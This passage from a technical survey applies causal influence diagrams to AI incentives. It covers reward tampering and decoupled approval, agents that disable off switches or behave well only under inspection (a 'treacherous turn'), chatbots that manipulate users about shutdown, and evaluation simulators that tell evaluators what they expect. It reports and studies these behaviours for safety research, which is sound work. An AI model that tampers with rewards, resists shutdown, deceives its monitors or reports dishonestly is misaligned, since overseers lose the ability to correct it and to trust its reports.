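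where $X^{\pi}$ is the value of $X$ under policy $\pi$, $\mathrm{dist}$ is a measure of distance, and $c$ is a positive threshold.

A single-decision diagram admits an impact incentive on $X$ if and only if directed paths lead from the decision to both $X$ and a utility. These paths can be separate, unlike with a control incentive. The lecturer's diagram therefore admits an impact incentive on the campus café, but no control incentive. Whether there is an impact in a particular model also depends on the baseline policy used for comparison. If the best policy is to go online, the lecturer has an impact on the café compared with a policy of staying offline, but none compared with a policy of always going online.

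A path-specific objective does not remove the impact incentive from the recommender's diagram, because the posts still affect both opinions and the recommender's score.

Designers who want to limit the impact itself can penalize the agent for moving $X$ away from its baseline. Carey points out that this creates a control incentive on $X$, because the agent gains by keeping $X$ at its baseline. Designers sometimes want this. If political activists are posting extremist material, a recommender with such a penalty has an incentive to suppress it, while one with a path-specific objective has no incentive to protect its users' opinions. But the penalty also gives the recommender an incentive to stop users from discovering new interests.

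The penalty also has a practical advantage, because designers can base it on the difference between the distributions of $X$ under the two policies, which they can measure by experiment, instead of on what would have happened to each user. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a related method that predicts, before deployment, how a recommender will change users' preferences and penalises departures from a set of "safe shifts". In simulations, penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts. The method still needs a model of how users choose, and there is no ground truth for their preferences.

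### Earlier proposals as special cases

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier designs already replace a delicate state with an imagined one:

| Design | Delicate state | What replaces it in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks predicted by a frozen preference model | User's opinions | Their original value |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | Reward function | Its current value |
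| Counterfactual reward function | Feedback on the reward | Feedback under a safe policy |
| Moving recommenders between groups of users | Users' preferences | Preferences that other recommenders have influenced |
| Decoupled approval | Mechanism that produces the reward | Its state after a separately sampled action |

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces decoupled approval. A supervisor scores each action, taking its long-term consequences into account. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

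For example, suppose working deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the agent's next score. An ordinary agent gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent that currently tampers half the time gets an average of 1 + 5 = 6 when it asks about working and 0 + 5 = 5 when it asks about tampering. Tampering raises both averages by the same amount, so the agent learns to work.

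For an agent that learns by policy gradients, which adjust the probability of each action in proportion to its score, the proof takes one line. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ the true approval and $c_{s'}$ the extra points. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

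The last term is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so any changes in them cancel out. The two expectations can be separated only because the agent draws its two actions independently.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D world where agents collect apples and the distance between two movable blocks stores the feedback. A standard agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. The policy-gradient agent tampered in 18% with ordinary approval and in 6% with decoupled approval. An agent trained on rewards it could not alter also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the decoupled agent's remaining disturbances look like side effects. They did little harm, since it still collected almost as much reward (13.7 compared with 14.8). On this task, the feedback was stable enough for the method to work.

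The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about. An agent that persuaded its supervisor to approve of tampering in particular would break this assumption, and decoupling would not help.

All the designs in the table also depend on stability. For example, the change-blind agent may still alter its reward function as a side effect of taking the shortest path.

### Who decides what is delicate

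Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of which state is delicate "a complicated ethical decision". *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows how much this choice matters. Users initially like clickbait more than ordinary news, but it soon makes them lose trust in the recommendations and enjoy them less. A recommender that plans far enough ahead to maximise users' enjoyment avoids clickbait until the last step. Carroll and colleagues compare it with one that judges every step by the preferences users would have had without its influence, an objective they trace partly to Farquhar and colleagues. The second recommender always shows clickbait, because the loss of trust never lowers its score.

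Ignoring a delicate state thus removes the agent's reason to protect that state as well as its reason to exploit it. Designers could avoid this problem by classifying trust as robust, as Farquhar and colleagues did with loyalty. However, the simulated recommender could still gain by attracting the users who were easiest to predict, and people with unusual tastes might object to this.

The baseline is just as open to dispute. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from what would happen if the system did nothing, but a recommender has to show something. In the clickbait example, they treat showing news as doing nothing, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

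Even an undisputed baseline can lead to bad advice. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although a poet's life would make him unhappy. Without an assistant, he keeps the ambition but never acts on it. An assistant that serves the preferences he would have had in its absence pushes him into poetry, which he then hates.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their most careful proposal allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences they could come to have. In many cases, inaction is the only policy that meets this condition.

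Kanwal and Tran give up on neutrality because, they argue, AI systems inevitably shape preferences. They don't consider this bad in itself, but they think designers should set limits on it. In their mathematical sketch, a system maximises its estimate of a person's well-being subject to constraints. One limits conflict between the person's short-term wants and longer-term values, and another limits how much the person later regrets the outcome. A system can satisfy the regret constraint by changing what the person ends up wanting, a weakness Carroll and colleagues identified in objectives based on final preferences. Kanwal and Tran add constraints against manipulation for this reason, but someone still has to decide how much change each constraint allows.

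## Agents whose actions can be overridden or stopped

Besides relying on an AI system's objective, the people who supervise it can replace an action before it takes effect or switch the system off. Whether the system learns to work around these interventions depends on its learning algorithm as well as its environment and reward. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) trained agents with four learning algorithms under the same supervisor and got three different policies.

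### The chosen action and the executed one

In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent with policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. Langlois and Everitt add an action selection function,

$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

which gives the probability that $a$ is the action that actually happens. They call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*. If nobody interferes, $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \pi(a \mid s)$. Since the function takes the whole policy as input, it can describe a supervisor who forbids certain actions, an inspector who examines a neural network before letting it act, or damage to a robot's motors.

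An agent can avoid having its actions modified in two ways. It can steer towards states where modifications restrict it less, for example by disabling its off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to do this an *adversarial state incentive*. The agent can also shape its policy so that it does not trigger modifications, for example by looking harmless to an inspector. They call this tendency an *adversarial policy incentive*. They cite an experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions.

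To analyse these incentives, they treat the choice of a policy $\Pi$ as the decision and $\mathcal{P}_A$ as a variable that the policy may depend on:

$$\mathcal{P}_A \to \Pi \to A_0 \to S_1 \to A_1 \to R_1, \qquad \mathcal{P}_A \to A_1.$$

The two routes from $\mathcal{P}_A$ meet at $A_1$, after the policy has influenced the state $S_1$, so the diagram admits an adversarial state incentive. The diagram has another arrow from $\mathcal{P}_A$ to $A_0$, where the routes meet before the policy has influenced any state, so it also admits an adversarial policy incentive. Both are kinds of response incentive on $\mathcal{P}_A$, because the best policy changes when the rule for overriding changes.

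### A supervisor who runs a simulation

In the main experiment, an agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and gets its choice 90% of the time. In either setting, it can complete the task honestly, exploit a flaw in the reward function, or abort. Honest completion earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 for real, exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3, and aborting gives a reward of −3 in both. Whenever the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor first runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real one abort.

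Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, for 10 million steps, and each algorithm produced the same policy in every run. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual SARSA | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
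| Evolution strategy | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose the real task and always completed it honestly would average a reward of 1.8, so three of the four algorithms learned policies that earned less than honesty would have. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave well only in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates until the stakes are high enough. They say Q-learning and virtual SARSA are arguably preferable because they fail openly, which shows the supervisor that the reward function has a flaw.

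### What each algorithm optimises

Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value towards

$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The maximum covers every action, including those the supervisor would block. When the supervisor forces an abort, the algorithm attributes the loss of 3 to aborting and leaves its estimate for exploiting unchanged. Random exploration occasionally gets the agent past the simulation, so it also learns that exploiting the real task pays 3. It therefore values the real task at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 and the simulation at 1.2. It goes on choosing the real task, although this choice actually earns −2.6.

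Empirical SARSA replaces the maximum with the value of the action that actually happens next, which in the real task is nearly always an abort. Leaving exploration aside, the algorithm values the real task at −2.6 and the simulation at 0.6, so it chooses the simulation. If it ends up in the real task, it compares the available actions as if it were free to carry them out, and prefers the one worth 3 to the one worth 2. It takes future overrides into account but ignores the one it is about to face, which gives it an adversarial state incentive but no adversarial policy incentive.

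Virtual SARSA draws the next action from the agent's own policy, whether or not the supervisor would allow it, so it gives the same result as Q-learning. An evolution strategy makes no assumptions about how actions lead to rewards. It tries variations of the whole policy and keeps those that receive the most reward, so anything that affects total reward can affect which policy it learns.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the best policy for the unmodified process, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. A supervisor who always blocks an action can prevent the agent from meeting that condition. Virtual SARSA has the same guarantee if it also gradually stops exploring. Empirical SARSA converges only if its equations have a solution, and they may not. In one counterexample, the environment blocks an action only if the policy chooses it with certainty. The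 action looks best until the agent always chooses it, and then it looks bad, so no policy is stable.

These results extend earlier work on *safe interruptibility*, which is roughly the property that interrupting an agent doesn't change what it learns to do. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that Q-learning and a modified form of SARSA have this property when interruptions temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed one, while ordinary SARSA does not. Jan Leike and colleagues suggested that this is because Q-learning learns about a policy different from its current one, while SARSA learns about its current policy. Virtual SARSA is a counterexample, because it learns about its current policy and still ignores modifications.

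A diagram of the environment and the reward is therefore not enough to predict what a trained agent will do. Langlois and Everitt diagram the problem that an algorithm in effect solves, which may differ from the process that produces its training data. They keep the arrows from $\mathcal{P}_A$ to the actions for an evolution strategy but delete them for Q-learning, which removes both adversarial incentives. An analyst must examine the update rule to choose between the two diagrams, as with the agents that ignore changes to their reward functions.

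For some algorithms, neither diagram is right. In another experiment, three actions give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the environment tends to substitute whichever actions the policy makes least likely. Q-learning always chooses the first action and averages −0.46. The evolution strategy mostly chooses the worst action, which leads the environment to substitute a better one, and averages 0.55. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, splits its choices almost evenly between the first two actions and averages −0.54. It neither ignores the modification nor fully exploits it, and Langlois and Everitt leave open what it optimises.

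### The off switch and the whisky

Ignoring modifications can be unsafe. Langlois and Everitt also adapted two small grid environments from Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor has a 50% chance of permanently stopping the agent on its way to a goal, unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky on its way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but 90% of the agent's actions then become random moves, mostly away from the goal.

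Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, though virtual SARSA sometimes changed strategy during training on the off-switch grid. Empirical SARSA and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. No algorithm did what its designers would want on both grids, because each one either accounted for modifications or ignored them. The main text gives 15 runs of 100 million steps for each algorithm, while the appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million.

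Designers can get both right by deciding which action to record on each grid. If they record the action that the agent *chose* after drinking, Q-learning treats the drunken stumbling as part of how the world works and learns to avoid the whisky. But recording the chosen action on the other grid would teach Q-learning to disable the off switch. The system's safety can therefore depend on which action they record, and no diagram of the grid shows this. Designers can't use this solution if a modification depends on what the policy does elsewhere, as it did with the supervisor's simulation.

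### Two drawings of an override

Langlois and Everitt's diagram has an arrow from $\mathcal{P}_A$ into the policy, which is a decision node, so a reader might conclude that the agent can see whether the supervisor will intervene. Kenton and colleagues redrew the case to avoid this. In their version, each decision $D$ affects the world only through $X$, the action that actually happens:

$$D \to X \to \text{next state} \to U.$$

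The agent observes only the state. The mechanism $\widetilde{X}$ represents the override rule, and the mechanised graph has an arrow from $\widetilde{X}$ to $\widetilde{D}$ because the best decision rule depends on how overrides work.

The new diagram separates what the agent sees when it acts from what training adapts to. But the arrow from $\widetilde{X}$ to $\widetilde{D}$ rests on the assumption that agents respond optimally to any change in the mechanisms, and Q-learning agents do not. If experimenters changed the rule for overriding and retrained a Q-learning agent, its policy would stay the same, so the test that Kenton and colleagues propose would show no arrow. The mechanised graph can represent either result, but someone has to run the experiment or study the algorithm to know which one to draw.

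When the supervisor runs a simulation, whether they block an action depends on the agent's policy, so the graph also needs an arrow from $\widetilde{D}$ to $\widetilde{X}$. Since $X$ is not a decision, this arrow breaks Kenton and colleagues' condition for trusting a graphical analysis, as the fitted click model's arrow did. The same is true of any supervisor who inspects the policy before deciding whether to intervene.

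As with the actor and critic, the incentives an analyst finds also depend on which part of the system they draw as the agent. Carey draws one Q-learning system in two ways, and only one of the diagrams admits a control incentive on the next state.

### Responding to a request to stop

An override works whether or not the agent cooperates. A request to shut down may work only if the agent carries it out. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a *shutdown problem* as a diagram with two decisions by an AI system and a path

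$$D_1 \dashrightarrow H \dashrightarrow D_2 \dashrightarrow S \dashrightarrow U.$$

After the system's first decision, a person makes a request $H$, where $H = 0$ means "shut down". The system then makes its second decision, $D_2$. The variable $S$ is 0 if the system and any other agents it created have shut down, and $U$ is the person's utility. Separating $D_2$ from $S$ allows for a system that tries to obey but has already created agents that will keep running. Carey's thesis also calls these diagrams *shutdown games*.

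Their main example is a chatbot. Half of its users value the conversation, which is worth 1 to them, and it is worth −1 to the rest. Ending it is worth 0. Users normally ask the chatbot to continue if they value the conversation and to stop if they do not, but the chatbot can manipulate them into making the opposite request. Combining its two decisions gives four policies:

| Chatbot's policy | User who values the conversation | User who does not | User's average utility |
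|---|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, obey | Continues | Stops | 0.5 |
| Manipulate, do the opposite | Continues | Stops | 0.5 |
| Manipulate, obey | Stops | Continues | −0.5 |
| Don't manipulate, do the opposite | Stops | Continues | −0.5 |

If designers reward the chatbot for time spent in conversation, its best policy is to keep talking. The request gives it no useful information, so there is no response incentive on the request. Designers want a response incentive here because a system cannot obey a command without responding to it, whereas designers who worry about fairness try to rule out response incentives on attributes such as race. Rewarding the chatbot with the user's utility creates the desired incentive. The request reveals what the user values, whether or not the chatbot has manipulated the user, and every optimal second decision depends on the request.

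However, all four policies in the table respond to the request, and two of them leave users worse off than an immediate shutdown would. A response incentive requires only that the decision change with the request. The change may be in the wrong direction, and the user may not have made the request freely. Carey notes that safe shutdown depends on precisely how one variable responds to another, which the graphical criteria cannot show.

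Giving an agent an incentive to obey a request to stop can also give it an incentive to influence the request. Suppose the designers keep the reward of 1 for a continued conversation and subtract 2 if the chatbot continues after a request to stop. The chatbot now has a reason to obey, but the penalty adds a path from its first decision through the request to its reward, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the request. An honest chatbot averages 0.5, while one that could flatter every user into asking for more would average 1.

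### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: the system always shuts down when someone sets the request to "shut down", or $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$.
- *Vigilance*: the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know and what the system would actually do, they can expect to be better off if it shuts down.
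- *Caution*: shutting the system down does no harm in expectation, or $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

These conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is not negative. In situations where shutdown is better, a vigilant person requests it and an obedient system complies, so the result is the same as shutdown. In all other situations, letting the system run is at least as good as shutdown. Therefore

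$$\mathbb{E}[U] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \;\geq\; 0,$$

where the second inequality is caution. Without caution, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant person would not dare to turn it off.

The chatbot that manipulates and obeys shows why obedience is not enough. It does what its users ask, but the users who should ask it to stop ask it to continue, so they are not vigilant. The chatbot that manipulates and does the opposite of what its users ask fails only on obedience. Its users count as vigilant because it stops whenever stopping is better for them.

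This disobedient chatbot serves its users as well as the honest one does. Carey and Everitt call such a policy *shutdown aligned*, because it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks it to. A policy that is both cautious and shutdown aligned also guarantees non-negative expected utility, and shutdown alignment does not require constant supervision. But the disobedient chatbot can do worse than the honest one if users change their minds. Suppose they come to care only about being in charge, so that a conversation is worth 1 if they asked for it and −1 if they asked the chatbot to stop. The honest chatbot still averages 0.5, but the disobedient one now averages −0.5.

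Carey and Everitt prove a general version of this. A policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it does at least as well as shutdown under every change in the person's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. They take this as a formal reason to prefer a system that follows instructions to one that merely predicts what people want. A shutdown-aligned system will still follow actual requests if it is cautious, controls its own shutdown, doesn't shut down every time, and remains unsure whether shutdown would be better for a person who requests it. The disobedient chatbot fails the last condition because it knows exactly what each user values.

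The definition allows systems that are manipulative or useless. A shutdown-instructable system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good enough that a vigilant person would let it continue. A system that provoked every user into asking it to stop, and then stopped, would also meet all three conditions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) rules this out by requiring that a system neither block nor cause its own shutdown, and that it pursue its goals effectively in the meantime. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because a system whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps *should* encourage people to stop it. It also limits the requirements to specified circumstances, since the right response to a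 request may vary.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker definition, under which an agent does not resist shutdown if it eventually shuts down, even if it first delays or influences the decision. The paper describes shutdown instructability as stronger and more nuanced. Carey and Everitt's conditions concern behaviour rather than intentions, so testers do not need access to a system's internals. Such tests already matter because unfinished tasks lead some frontier language models to resist shutdown, according to a paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of agents' behaviour into shutdown tests.

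### Training a system to accept shutdown

*Utility indifference* gives an agent a compensating reward for shutting down, set so that the agent gains nothing by encouraging or preventing a shutdown request. The agent then makes its first decision as if no such request would ever come. This removes its reason to interfere with the request, but also its reason to prepare for one, so it may create other agents that cannot be shut down.

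*Causal indifference* maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)],$$

where $R^N$ rewards the normal task and $R^S$ rewards shutting down. This is a path-specific objective that cuts the path from the first decision to the request. The agent also has to be ready for either request, so it avoids creating agents that would keep running.

Neither method ensures vigilance. Both remove the agent's control incentive on the request, but the agent can still change the request as a side effect. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulating the user happens to earn extra reward on the normal task, so both kinds of agent manipulate the user and then obey. Some users fail to request shutdown when they should, and their expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than shutdown.

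Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals and serves them, fails in a different way. In one example, a person wants one of three things, and manipulation scrambles their request in one of two ways. The system does slightly better by manipulating the person and then unscrambling the request, assuming the way it considers more likely. If that assumption is wrong, the person's expected utility is −2/3. A system that leaves the person alone and does as they ask gives them an expected utility of 2/3 in both cases.

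A similar problem arises when the system knows things that people do not. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. The agent may be right that continuing is better, but an overseer who lacks its information cannot easily tell it apart from an agent that is wrong.

Carey and Everitt propose maximising any reward function with obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints. If any policy satisfies all three, this method finds one, and that policy is shutdown-instructable by definition. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no single reward function can meet all five of its criteria for accepting correction across a broad class of problems, which is a reason to look beyond ordinary reward maximisation. The proof covers agents that maximise one discounted sum of rewards,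 so it does not rule out an agent with separate constraints.

The constraints are hard to write. The definitions of vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function, and designers who had that function could tell the system to maximise it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations. Penalties for large or irreversible effects might make a system cautious, and AI advisers that debate its plans might keep people vigilant. But the guarantee requires vigilance with probability one, and Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short.

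Obedience does not depend on anyone's values, but designers still have to define what counts as shutdown. Cutting the power is enough for a simple program, but it could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity grid, and it would achieve little if the system had already passed its work to other agents.

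## A question-answering system trained to be honest

People need to know what an AI system is doing to decide when to stop it. A system that honestly reported its beliefs could tell them, but they cannot check its answers on the questions where they most need its help. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a system that guards a diamond. People choose among the system's plans by looking at the camera footage it predicts for each one. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the footage looks the same as if the diamond were safe. To predict that footage, the system must in some sense have worked out that the thief would tamper with the camera. The problem is how to train it to say so when asked.

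*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, states this problem using causal influence diagrams. It proves that, under one condition on the training method, training may produce a system that tells its evaluators what they would believe anyway.

### A diagram of the world and a diagram of the system's beliefs

One of the paper's examples is a system that judges whether code is correct. A human engineer reads the same snippet and gives a verdict, and the system earns 1 point if its answer matches. One way to draw this is

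$$\text{code} \to \text{answer} \to \text{reward} \leftarrow \text{verdict} \leftarrow \text{code}, \qquad \text{code} \to \text{correctness}.$$

Correctness is *latent* for the engineer, who can infer it from the code but cannot observe it. Developers cannot make a reward depend directly on something they do not observe, so the diagram has no arrow from correctness to the reward.

This is an objective diagram, which shows how the environment really works. Friedl and colleagues add a subjective diagram, which shows how the system believes the environment works. They assume that both diagrams contain the same variables and that the system is right about what it observes, but the arrows and probabilities can differ. For example, a football referee may wrongly think someone has bribed the linesmen. The objective diagram has an arrow from whether a player is offside to the linesmen's report,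 which the referee's subjective diagram lacks.

An answer is *truthful* if it gives the actual value of the variable in question. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the system considers most likely. For a question about $Y$, the answer $y$ is honest if

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \;\geq\; \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D)$$

for every other value $\hat{y}$, where $\mathcal{M}^A$ is the subjective model and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the system observes. The suspicious referee who overrules an accurate linesman is honest but not truthful. So is a trusting referee on the rare occasions when the linesmen are wrong. The definition concerns best guesses, so a reviewer that is 60% confident in a snippet can honestly call it correct without mentioning any doubt.

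In this paper, an *agent* is a map from changes in the environment to policies. It is *robustly capable* if its policy is optimal after every such change. For instance, a weather reporter that learns its wind gauge has jammed stops repeating "no wind" and infers the wind from its other instruments. Unlike the delivery robot with frozen weights, a robustly capable agent adapts without retraining.

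Where developers can check the truth, rewarding it also encourages honesty. If a true answer earns 1 point, the expected reward for an answer is the probability the system assigns to it, so the system does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely. Friedl and colleagues also prove that for a sufficiently capable agent the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones, provided the agent is in a position to guess correctly. They show that this demanding condition holds only if the agent's observations settle the question with probability 1.

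### Thirty bugs the engineer misses

Suppose the engineer judges all 1,000 training snippets correctly. After training, the system reviews 100 harder snippets, which contain 30 bugs that the engineer would miss. The system recognises all 30. It could have learned to report either its best guess about the code or what the engineer would say.

| What the system reports | Points on 1,000 training snippets | Correct answers on 100 harder snippets | Answers the engineer would reward on those 100 |
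|---|---|---|---|
| Its best guess about the code | 1,000 | 100 | 70 |
| The engineer's likely verdict | 1,000 | 70 | 100 |

Friedl and colleagues call a system that reports the likely verdict an *evaluation simulator*. Christiano and colleagues had called it a human simulator and pointed out that it would have the same training loss as an honest system. If the same engineer tested both systems on the harder snippets, the simulator would get full marks and the honest system would lose 30 points for correct answers.

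### The lemma and the two theorems

A training environment is *ambiguous* between two utility functions if both have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. One utility function *substantially diverges* from another if, on some distribution, every policy that maximises the first scores very badly on the second. An agent shows *goal misgeneralisation* if it is optimal for the training objective on every training distribution but, on new distributions, is optimal for some other utility function and scores very badly on the training objective. A reviewer that answered at random on the harder snippets would not meet this definition, because it would no longer be competent.

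The paper's lemma concerns a training method that may output any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between the training objective and a substantially divergent alternative, the method may output an agent that goal misgeneralises. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for the alternative everywhere. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for the training objective throughout training, so the method may output it. Because the two objectives diverge, the agent does very badly on the training objective somewhere outside the training distributions.

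The lemma gives an impossibility theorem for honesty. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some on another distribution. If training does not favor any of the agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions over the others, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The paper's other theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If those mistakes are *learnable*, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. Suppose the engineer misjudges 30 of every 100 training snippets. If the mistakes are random, the truth is still the best prediction of each verdict, and an honest system earns 70 points on average, which no other policy can beat. But if the 30 mistakes are predictable because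 the engineer misses every bug that depends on timing and makes no other mistakes, a system that approves code with those bugs earns all 100.

To be dishonest, a system must believe something other than what it says. The proof derives this mismatch from the result that sufficiently capable agents guess correctly. That result applies only to agents that behave near-optimally after a very wide range of changes in the environment. A system that has matched the engineer only on training snippets might believe that timing bugs are harmless, and would then give the engineer's wrong answers honestly.

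### How indifferent is training?

The lemma's proof is short because the result follows mostly from the indifference condition. By the paper's definition, a training method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one from any starting point.

The phrase "for all the developers know" makes this partly a condition on the developers' knowledge. A method that always produced honest systems would still count as indifferent if nobody had yet discovered why it did. The theorem also concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't distinguish a method that produces a simulator once in a thousand runs from one that nearly always does.

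The words "from any starting point" make the condition harder to meet. Suppose a system is already honest and makes no errors on the training snippets. An algorithm that changes nothing when there are no errors will leave it honest, so the algorithm is not indifferent. But the developers then need some other way to get an honest system to start from.

The paper's abstract says that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee honesty. The proof does not establish this, because even if two agents give the same answers throughout training, the algorithm may still always produce the honest one if its function is easier for a neural network to learn.

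Real training favours some functions over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. It also cites experiments by Collin Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker models' errors. A model that corrects predictable errors in its training labels earns less than the maximum training reward, so the theorem about learnable mistakes does not apply to it, and imperfect optimisation can therefore help honesty.

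Whether a preference for simplicity favours honesty in general is less clear. Christiano and colleagues considered adding penalties to training that would make simulation costlier than honesty, and found a possible counterexample to each:

- A penalty on complexity might work because a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while an honest system only has to translate its own concepts into theirs. But the translation could become more complex as the system's model of the world grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.
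- A penalty on computation time faces a similar problem, although an honest system has an advantage here because it can reuse work that it has already done to make its predictions.
- A penalty on inconsistency compares answers to related questions. If two snippets contain the same bug and it is obvious in only one of them, a simulator may report it only there. But a simulator could also learn to keep its answers consistent.

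They describe their case against the consistency check as "very far from watertight". They look for any plausible world in which a proposal could fail, so a counterexample does not show that the penalty would fail in practice. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later contest drew 197 proposals, most of which explored approaches that the centre had also considered. If developers could reliably read a system's beliefs from its activations, rewarding the system based on those beliefs would also break the indifference.

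Harris and colleagues try to use simulation rather than prevent it. In each training example, they tell the model how reliable the evaluator is, and after training they describe an ideal evaluator. In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. Rejecting a wrong sum earned 1 point, and accepting it earned $s$ points, with $s$ varying between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, and at test time it described an evaluator with $s = 0$. False agreement averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%.

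Of nine runs that differed only in their random seeds, six learned to use the description and three stayed sycophantic. The three fell short on the training objective itself, so their failures are not goal misgeneralisation as defined above. If the values of $s$ were evenly spread, a model that accepted every wrong sum would average 1 point on them, while one that rejected them whenever $s$ was below 1 would average 1.125. The test also required little generalisation, since rejecting wrong sums was already the best policy for every $s$ below 1.

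### Training on the cases that tell goals apart

Developers can also reduce the ambiguity directly by training on cases where the two goals lead to different answers. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a mouse in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" usually lead to the same behaviour.

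They prove that a few exceptions are not enough to guarantee that ordinary training rejects a policy that always goes to the corner. Training may accept that policy if it accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward and at most a proportion $\varepsilon$ of the mazes separate the goals. The lemma's exact tie is therefore not essential. If 5 of the 1,000 training snippets contained bugs that the engineer would miss, and someone else had labelled those snippets correctly, a simulator would still score 99.5%.

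They propose minimising the worst-case *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result. An adversary chooses the mazes where the policy has the most regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under every deployment distribution over the same set of mazes. In their grid-world experiments, current methods of this kind were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than ordinary training, but did not always prevent it.

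The guarantee assumes that developers can train on the cases that separate the goals, and that the reward is reliable on those cases. The code reviewer's developers lack a reliable reward. If the adversary measures regret by the engineer's verdicts, it will never find a snippet on which the simulator falls short. Training on the 100 harder snippets with those verdicts would make matters worse, because the simulator would earn 30 points more than the honest system.

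Developers could plant bugs that the engineer does not know about. This would penalise a system for reporting the engineer's verdict, but not for reporting what the developers know, so the theorem applies again with the developers as the evaluator. Planted bugs can thus extend honest answers only to what somebody already knows, so they do not solve the original problem, which was about questions nobody knows the answer to.

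### Whose objective the diagram shows

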